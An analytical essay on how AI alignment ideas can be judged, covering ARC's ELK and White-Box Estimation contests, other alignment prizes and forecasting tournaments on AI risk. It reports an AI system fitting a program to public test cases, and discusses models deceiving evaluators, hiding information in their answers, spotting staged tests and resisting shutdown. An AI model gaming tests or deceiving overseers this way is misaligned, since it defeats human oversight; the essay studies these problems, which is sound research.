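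Forecasts would give faster feedback. Before each new generation of models, reviewers could write down which methods they expected to keep working, and later count how often they were right. Leike's experience is one example. In early 2025 he was nervous about models that cheated and deceived, and wrote an internal memo about it. Later that year, simple changes to training made the models much better behaved, and he says the memo "didn't age well". That is encouraging about the models, but it also shows that a leading specialist misjudged a problem in his own field less than a year ahead.

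Good results on current models will not settle the dispute, because both sides can explain them. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. An Anthropic researcher, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise considers most current models fairly well aligned but the problem unsolved. A more hopeful commenter on that post argues that pessimists expected AI to look like ruthless optimisation, and that since it has turned out more human-like, people should trust the pessimists' view less. But Yudkowsky had allowed for good early results, predicting in point 13 that many problems will appear only in systems capable enough to hide them.

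Leike expects AI systems to improve gradually, so that researchers can adjust their safeguards as they go, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now think alignment must work the first time. Christiano has argued that researchers can almost certainly study in the laboratory how models exploit flaws in their rewards, and he gives better than even odds that they can do the same for deception, if it turns out to be a problem. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time. His fear would look better founded if a method that had passed every test suddenly failed on a slightly more capable model, in a way that reviewers neither predicted nor could explain afterwards. Leike would have more reason for confidence if reviewers caught several such failures early and predicted the next ones.

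If models improve gradually, researchers can retest the engineer's method on each new one, so their opinions of it will be based on the kind of repeated feedback that Kahneman and Klein say good judgment needs. If capability jumps, the last models they tested will be very different from the one that matters, and they will have to rely on his argument to judge the method.

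## What happened when alignment problems were posted for prizes?

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways to make an AI model report what it knows, but nobody could test the proposals. In 2026 it offered prizes for estimating a neural network's average outputs, which a computer can score. Because the organisation and its long-term aim are the same, comparing these contests shows more about the effect of a decisive test than the InnoCentive data can. But the contests also differ in who did the work, since most of the 2026 entrants who have described their methods had AI systems running their experiments.

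### The diamond and the camera

ARC calls the 2022 problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its standard example, a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal, and an AI model called the predictor learns from video to predict what the camera will show next. To predict well, it may need to work out what is really happening in the room. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, then takes the diamond. The predictor may represent the theft in its internal calculations, but the video it predicts still shows a diamond, so anyone watching it will think the diamond is safe.

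ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to read those internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" puts the information in the predictor's calculations into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when someone has faked what the camera shows, and people can't include those cases in the training data because they don't know the right answer. The simulator may also be simpler, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that would produce the translator.

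### Surviving every listed counterexample

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced the contest and described it as a kind of game. One player proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which a model trained that way would give false answers despite knowing better. ARC listed the situations it had already thought of, and an entry earned at least $5,000 if it handled all of them. If ARC posted another situation during the contest, later entries had to handle that too. ARC reserved the top prize of $50,000 for a promising strategy that it had not considered, or one that took a new idea to break.

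This is a refutation-only check, so a strategy that the breaker can't defeat may still be unsound.

The refutations were also weaker than opening a padlock, because nobody tested the strategies on a real system. The breaker only had to describe a situation that ARC considered possible, and ARC acknowledged that such situations might never come up in practice. For one group of strategies, ARC offered a counterexample that it said might take a computer unreasonably long to carry out. The rule could therefore reject a strategy that would have worked on every system anyone ever builds.

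One reader of the results thought it was a mistake to require a solution to work for every possible model. Many different models fit the same data, the reader argued, so any solution has to assume something about how a model is structured, and the requirement excludes the most promising ideas. Mark Xu of ARC had written that the team would probably keep this strict version of the problem until they found a fundamental reason why nobody could solve it.

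### What the 197 proposals contained

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, but none won the $50,000 prize.

A popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. For example, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and honest answers would help it a lot. ARC objected that the reporter could encode information in its choice of words, so its answers could be useful without being honest. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so proposals vulnerable to it earned at most an honourable mention.

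Some entrants had blocked the trick by restricting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to suppose that the reporter hid its message in details that nothing else determined, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. It counted this as a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes, although the proposals had not solved the problem.

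Another idea used a series of robberies in which the screen goes up faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames and never appears on the video. A translator would describe the ninth and tenth robberies in almost the same way, but a simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond was safe. So trainers might penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. ARC replied that trainers can only measure such changes inside the predictor, which might store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the text but a large change in what it describes.

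ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families like these and gave counterexamples to each family. It was surprised by how many people entered and how good their work was, and several proposals contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than it had expected.

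Given Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation for outsider success, one would expect more variety. The entries may have converged partly because ARC's report gave entrants its own way of describing the problem, several example strategies, and advice on which directions looked promising. The entrants may also have been alike to begin with, since ARC invited comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people already discuss alignment. ARC's account of the results doesn't give their backgrounds. So the contest is poor evidence about outsiders in either direction.

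The contest was better evidence that people could learn the problem quickly, which was one of ARC's stated purposes. ARC encouraged "dumb" questions, offered to comment on rough outlines, and said it wasn't trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. The deadline was in mid-February, and by the time of the results ARC had spent about nine months on the problem. Many entrants reached some of the same ideas as ARC's researchers in far less time.

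### Fuzzy judgment calls

Applying the rule took a lot of judgment, even though it looked strict. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also said that it had no doubt made mistakes it didn't have time to correct, and that missing out on a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a new counterexample. One family of strategies limited how much of the predictor's internal state the reporter could see. The counterexample to some of these had the same structure as one already on ARC's list but was technically different, so it was unclear under the rule whether they deserved a prize. Fortunately for ARC, most of these proposals had other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

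An entrant who received an honourable mention commented that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. An ARC researcher replied that ARC had put it in a different family of proposals, which had a different counterexample. The entrant explained why that one didn't apply either. The researcher reread the proposal, admitted misremembering it, wrote a new interpretation of it, and offered a counterexample to that interpretation. The entrant sent a more precise version, and the researcher replied that it still left out details that would lead to totally different behaviour.

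Both sides were patient and competent, but they still had trouble agreeing on what the proposal was, let alone whether it worked. The ELK entrant had no evidence outside the argument to point to, whereas a chemist on InnoCentive who thought the seeker had misread an answer could at least point to an experiment. Any outsider who expresses ideas in another field's vocabulary would face the same difficulty, probably more severely.

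Soon after the contest, Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three. He expected that within a year ARC would either make significant progress or understand clearly why the problem was hard. None of the prizewinning ideas became an accepted solution. ARC later described its research as trying to combine formal verification, the mathematical proof of a system's properties, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. In a footnote to its 2026 contest announcement, ARC said its earlier prizes had been "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

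### A problem that a computer can score

The 2026 contest, which ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, has a similar motive. ARC wants to know whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might recognise a staged temptation and behave well, so testing it on many inputs might not reveal the danger, just as watching the video didn't reveal the theft. ARC hopes to detect it by analysing a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It can't yet do this well even for tiny trained networks, so it is starting with networks whose weights are random, and it calls the step from these to trained networks its "bet".

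In the first phase with score prizes, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Entrants had to write a program that estimates the result of the following procedure without enough compute to run it in full.

1. Draw 256 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, it outputs zero.
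3. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on through all 32 layers.
4. Repeat for every possible draw, and find the average output of each neuron in the last layer.

Written as a formula, with W(ℓ) for the weights of layer ℓ and ReLU for the rule that turns negative totals into zero, the layers compute

h(ℓ) = ReLU(W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1)), starting from the random input h(0),

and the target is the average of h(32).

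The average output of a first-layer neuron can be calculated exactly. The neuron's total follows a bell curve whose spread is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so its average output is that spread divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the spread. After the first layer, the outputs no longer follow a bell curve and they depend on one another. A formula that treats them more simply makes a small error at each layer, which carries over to the next.

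The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. One run takes about 4.2 million arithmetic operations. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), each program could use 272 billion operations per network, enough for about 65,000 runs. The organisers' reference answers used roughly 15,000 times as much computation, or about a billion runs.

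AIcrowd scores the last layer by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the estimates and the reference answers. It then multiplies the error by the share of the compute budget that the program used:

score = mean squared error × max(floor, compute used ÷ compute allowed)

Lower scores are better. The floor limits the reward for programs that use very little compute but are inaccurate. If a program exceeds its compute budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

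In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reported an error of 2.4 ten-millionths. The program used about 64% of its budget, so it scored 1.55 ten-millionths. Ordinary sampling scored about 6.5 ten-millionths.

This test settles how accurate a program is on these networks. Entrants can run it on networks they generate or by submitting to AIcrowd, which accepted up to 50 programs per team per day in Phase 1. In 2022, an entrant who wanted to know whether an idea qualified had to email ARC, which might not have had time to reply.

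### Sampling beat the formulas

ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether. In the warm-up round, with only eight layers, the leading entries seemed to build on ARC's formula-based method. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's AI-assisted survey of the published methods, explains much of the reason. One participant replaced quantities in the standard formula with their true values to see how much it could improve. Even with the exact average of every neuron and the exact relationship between every pair, the formula would have come only about fifth, so better estimates of those quantities could not have raised it further.

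The best documented programs still sampled inputs, but chose them carefully. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling, and the problem becomes spreading directions evenly over a sphere in 256 dimensions. Two teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions from a Kerdock design, a structure related to error-correcting codes. Another participant, kaileh57, published a proof that, for an idealised version of the network, no fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could do more than 0.023% better, along with software for checking the proof.

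Another team, Team Puffi, improved ARC's formula by adapting mathematics from cosmology that describes how very large-scale variations in density affect smaller regions. On 30 test networks, this cut the error in the last layer by 77%, but the result was still about eight times worse than the best kind of sampling.

These look like the successes that Jeppesen and Lakhani describe, in which a solver applies a technique that is routine in another field. But the write-ups don't show that a coding theorist or a cosmologist took part. An AI system trained on both literatures could suggest the connection to someone with expertise in neither. If that happened, a contest like this might benefit from knowledge in distant fields without attracting people who work in them, and its results would be weaker evidence about human outsiders.

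For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make formula-based methods more competitive. ARC had warned that it would change the set-up between rounds, and Phase 1 entrants kept their chance at the Phase 1 prizes. The longitude commissioners, by contrast, asked for more after Harrison had met their published terms.

The change does affect how to read the final result. In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry measured where plain sampling and an uncorrected formula are equally good. He or she reported that the two were almost exactly level on the Phase 1 networks, and that the formula did better on networks four times as wide, even at 48 layers. So if formulas win Phase 2, the shape of the network will be part of the reason.

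### Why ARC pays separately for understanding

ARC set aside $30,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes ($10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2) for the best "algorithmic contribution", which it awards at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) reserve this money for the method that most improves its understanding. ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance engineering or AI-written code that nobody can follow.

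All of those can improve a score. Sampling in particular could win the contest without bringing ARC closer to its aim, because ARC started this research out of concern that running a dangerous system many times won't reveal the danger. The score only measures how good an estimate is for random networks, so ARC itself has to judge whether the method contains an idea that will carry over to trained ones.

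The score still makes that judgment easier, because judges don't have to search for good programs among hundreds of poor ones. ARC expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring programs and reward the one whose new ideas improved most on known methods. In 2022 ARC had no such filter, so its researchers had to think through all 197 proposals.

The two kinds of prize give entrants conflicting incentives. A team that wants the score prize has a reason to hide its method until the contest ends. The census cites a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. But according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize.

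After August's final rescoring, the leading program on the public board belonged to a participant called ednacob, who had not published a method, and nobody else could explain how it worked. Its score was about 0.18 ten-millionths, five times better than the best documented entry and better than kaileh57's proof allows for a fixed set of directions. If it does as well on networks it has never seen, the organisers will have recognised an answer that nobody else could have produced. They could do this because they know exactly what a right answer looks like. Yudkowsky doubts that people can recognise such an answer for alignment as a whole.

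### Cheating the meter

Before the rescoring, two entries ranked above ednacob's, and one scored roughly a thousand times better than any documented method. Several participants argued on mathematical grounds that no published approach could explain such scores. The rescoring removed both entries, and one of the entrants reappeared in the middle of the table.

ARC had warned from the start that people could hack the software that counts arithmetic operations. One participant, mliston, found that the software undercounted one operation by about half, which roughly doubled the compute available. He used the bug to get his best public score, then disclosed it and declared the score invalid. Another participant, violeta, recorded that an AI system had fitted a program to the public test cases and that a second AI system noticed this during an audit.

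The public scores came from 50 networks. One participant calculated that a set this easy would come up by chance about one time in 500. Some teams probably tuned their programs to those 50. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on the contest's forum, the organisers replied that such teams should expect the tuning to show when AIcrowd re-ran their programs on fresh networks.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting software and cut the daily submission limit from 50 to 10. Automated checks now examine every program, AI agents look further into some of those they flag, and people review whatever remains unresolved. Keeping a test decisive can therefore take a good deal of expert judgment, especially when the test has a loophole and entrants can generate hundreds of attempts.

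### Who entered, and who did the work

Most entrants appear only under usernames, so there is no list of their fields to compare with Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey. One exception is jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 in Phase 1. He briefly held first place because he was awake when the round opened. He describes an unusually friendly competition in which one participant, keenanpepper, used his own computing time to generate two large sets of test networks and shared them with everyone, including his rivals.

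He also reports that nearly all the late write-ups described AI agents running most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. ARC encouraged this because it wanted to learn how far AI systems could get on a research problem with a clear score, though it wasn't sure it could draw general lessons from programs written mainly by AI.

Some participants were unsure what they had contributed. One, who wrote an 82-page report, said he hadn't edited a line of code in the whole competition and wondered whether he was the orchestrator or a sidekick. Another, a newcomer called bgrubbs1984, felt he had been "kind of worthless" in Phase 1. He thought that if he could have pictured what the mathematics meant physically, he might have brought in ideas from outside computer science instead of just handing an AI model a list of 200 ideas to try.

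AI help also creates work for the judges. In the forum thread *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, one entrant complained that reports of 20 to 50 pages were hard to read, partly because of AI-written prose, and suggested a limit of about ten pages. A reply asked for a more human touch to make the write-ups easier to review, and promised clearer guidelines. A long, fluent explanation used to be some evidence that its author understood the work. ARC now asks entrants to label any AI-generated explanations they haven't checked, and warns that it may skip reports that state dubious claims as fact.

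When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 programs and had not announced any Phase 1 prize results. Phase 2 takes entries until 17 October 2026, and one entrant says the Phase 2 winners will be announced on 15 November. So the public leaderboard is provisional, and ARC has yet to name the contribution that taught it most. ARC has learned that its formulas do worse than careful sampling on deep, narrow networks, and it can explain why in more detail than it could in May. That is useful to ARC, even though it had hoped for better formulas.

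### Two other contests from 2022 and 2023

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, asked for essays on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal but behaves well until conditions change. The other was the shutdown problem of how to build a capable system that won't resist being switched off. Alignment researchers judged the essays, and nobody could test whether an answer would work on the systems it was meant for.

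Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford who had worked in ethics and decision theory, was among the winners. He proposed training agents to have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later. He later published theorems about the shutdown problem in a philosophy journal, and he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly as he had proposed. Other people can check the theorems and repeat the experiments, so part of what began as an argument can now be tested decisively. Whether the idea would work in a very capable system is still a matter of argument.

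His case is probably the closest in these contests to that of the crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem, because he applied his own discipline's tools to a question that specialists had framed. He was already interested in AI safety, though, so machine learning was newer to him than the problem was.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so exceptions might point to problems that would get worse as models got larger. Entrants submitted sets of questions, and the organisers ran them on models of several sizes. Reviewers then judged how important and general each finding was.

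One winning task described a bet and its outcome, and asked whether the person had been right to take it. Larger models were more easily misled by the outcome. The task's author could enter as "The Floating Droid" because the organisers could run the questions without knowing who had written them. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers had offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but no task met their standard for a first or second prize.

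Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven winning tasks on a much larger model, trained with about five times as much compute. Performance still got worse with size on only four of them. On six others, it fell and then recovered as the models grew. The original measurements were sound, but they covered only the models that existed when the organisers ran the test, and most of the trends they found did not continue in later systems.

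| Contest | Success criterion | Grade of check | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prizes, 2022 | A training strategy survives every counterexample ARC has listed | Refutation-only check, with expert judgment in unclear cases | 197 proposals, with backgrounds not reported | 32 prizes. Most proposals repeated approaches ARC had considered, and none became an accepted solution |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Judges find an essay on goal misgeneralisation or shutdown promising | Expert judgment | Essay writers, including an Oxford philosopher who won | Thornley's idea led to published theorems and small experiments |
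| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Larger models do worse on the task, and reviewers find it important | Decisive test for the models tried, expert judgment for importance | Anyone with a set of questions, including a pseudonymous winner | Eleven third prizes. Only four of the trends held on a much larger model |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026, score prizes | Lowest error for the compute used, on networks the program has not seen | Decisive test, with human review for cheating | 311 ranked in Phase 1, many relying heavily on AI agents | Sampling led Phase 1, and Phase 2 closes on 17 October |
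| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026, contribution prizes | ARC finds that the method adds most to its understanding | Expert judgment, starting from the highest scores | Entrants who publish or send in a write-up | Undecided when Phase 2 opened |

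## Does a record on checkable questions support judgments about AI risk?

The alignment contests asked people to solve problems, but outsiders also offer opinions on how dangerous AI is. Some of them have an excellent record on checkable questions. The best known are superforecasters, generalists whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues selected for their accuracy in government-funded forecasting tournaments. Over a year or two, they answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be.

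Most superforecasters are outsiders to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament that asked superforecasters and specialists about the risk of human extinction by 2100, along with many shorter-term questions, some of which now have answers.

### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

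1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

At every stage people also explained their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words.

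Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so FRI instead paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast. Those who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). But predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting the future. Superforecasters were better than specialists at predicting others' forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists.

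The table shows the median forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio was similar for nuclear extinction, which nuclear specialists put at 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. So part of the gap may not be specific to AI. Specialists may understand their own field's dangers better, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it.

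The two groups had about four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because they faced little risk of being embarrassed by events. They note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts has another explanation, since people who think the danger is decades away would also make ordinary short-run forecasts.

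The participants weren't a random sample of either group. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant said his teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

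FRI therefore ran a smaller follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views converged very little.

### What has resolved so far

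By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Several were about AI progress, including the four in the table below. Three of those were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

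| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this treats the outcomes as independent. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so the specialists' true advantage is much smaller.

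The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

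Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

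More recent forecasts of AI progress have been closer, though not in every case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

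Superforecasters may also no longer expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median specialist on a new panel expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and specialists gave 9%. The questions and panels differ, so the comparison is rough, and none of the forecasts has resolved.

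### Why near-term accuracy reveals little about the century

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The scores therefore give readers no reason to prefer the views of either the worried or the unworried participants on AI risk. The finding is limited, because it is hard to rank similarly accurate people using 38 questions.

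A second difficulty is that the resolved questions concern only part of the disagreement. The risk from AI this century can be written as

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

if only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the follow-up, both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures puts the chance of catastrophe, once powerful AI arrives, at about 0.11% for the sceptics and 28% for the concerned. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Almost the whole disagreement is about what happens afterwards, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

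The timing of progress could still matter. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad AI outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of half the world's population. So many sceptics seem to think the danger is real but distant, and faster progress might bring it forward. This is the best reason to treat the superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks as relevant to their risk estimates. But when FRI asked both groups how they would react to possible events before 2030, the most informative question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

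One possible event was a finding by an independent evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it about a 1% chance of happening, so the expected change in their estimate was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. People may misjudge how they would react, but these were the strongest near-term disagreements the two sides could find together.

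Even the outcome in 2100 would hardly settle whether the specialists or the superforecasters had been right. If humans are still here, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave survival from AI a 99.62% chance and the specialists gave it 97%. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. For a repeated event such as a car accident, researchers can test forecasts of 3% and 0.38% by counting many cases, but there is only one century to observe here.

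Nobody knows whether skill on short-range questions extends to long-range ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, whose author would like to rely on aggregated forecasts, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions lasting up to two years, and Kahneman and Klein would expect their skill to depend on the feedback they received at that range. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that slow feedback and the lack of good proxies made such tournaments a poor fit for existential risk.

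Small probabilities are also hard to state. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction, their median answer was about 5% when asked in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when asked in odds. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because specialists had already considered the questions and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but FRI hadn't tested it on them.

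The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the superforecaster median on the institute's questions. Anyone who would defer to superforecasters about AI risk because of their scores should, by the same reasoning, give equal weight to these systems. Few people would, and their reluctance suggests that they want evidence beyond the scores.

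### A prize for changing the judges' minds

A funder can also post the question of AI risk directly and pay for the best argument. Open Philanthropy (2023), a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays on either the probability that AGI would exist by January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI, assuming AGI is developed by 2070.

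Nobody could check the answers, so the organisers defined success as influence on the judges. Without knowing who had written the entries, an initial panel screened out those that weren't in good faith. Judges then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners. Two-thirds of the weight went to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third to clarifying the concepts. Before the contest, the panel's estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. The judges were anonymous so that entrants couldn't write for one person's opinions.

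This criterion rewards persuasive essays even if they are wrong. It also depends on what the judges already believe. A correct essay that confirms their views changes little, while an essay sceptical of AI risk has more room to change the minds of judges who are worried about it.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. The two first prizes of $50,000 went to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years and one arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to lose their alignment suddenly as they become more capable. Of the other four winners, one argued that deceptive AI is unlikely by default, one used historical comparisons to estimate AI risk, one argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and one recalculated the risk by treating uncertainty differently.

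In a comment on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the organiser wrote that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that it was unsurprising for winners to be more sceptical than the panel, because the contest sought challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview. The judges liked some essays because they clearly stated a conclusion the judges rejected, and he could imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

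The essay on markets argues that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill them soon, they would save less and interest rates would rise. Because rates were low, it concludes that either such AI is far off or investors are wrong. This argument also appeals to a checkable record, because investors lose money when they misjudge ordinary events. Critics replied that most investors had never thought seriously about AGI. One also argued that hopes of extreme wealth or longer lives could lower interest rates instead, so the rates would be weak evidence either way.

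The dispute over the last of the six essays shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the choice of method. The essay combined survey answers using the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose one person thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance and another thinks it has a 0.01% chance. The ordinary average is 25%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 and about 0.0001, is about 0.01, or a probability of about 1%. The combined risk falls by a factor of 25 with no new evidence. A reader who defended the method said it had performed best on complex events with known outcomes. His defence assumes that the method also works on this question, which nobody in the exchange could test.

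Open Philanthropy gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize for the 2022 tournament, calling it the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for FRI's later research. The challenge consisted of estimates by people with good records on other questions, so Open Philanthropy still had to decide how much weight to give those records.

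### How can a layperson choose whom to believe?

Philosophers have studied how people who can't evaluate experts' arguments themselves can decide which experts to trust. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

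Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful of these. Anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can evaluate today. Most people can't evaluate an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in a particular town when she makes it, but on the day they can look up and see whether she was right. A novice who sees many such predictions come true has good reason to think the astronomer knows something.

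The tournament applies Goldman's test on a large scale, and it works well for AI progress. In 2022 few laypeople could have judged whether an AI system would soon match gold medallists at the Olympiad. By July 2025 they could check the result and see that the specialists had been less wrong, which is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more about the next few years of AI progress. But eclipses work as a test because the same calculations predict the next one, whereas forecasting benchmark scores doesn't draw on the same knowledge as judging whether people will keep control of a system more capable than they are.

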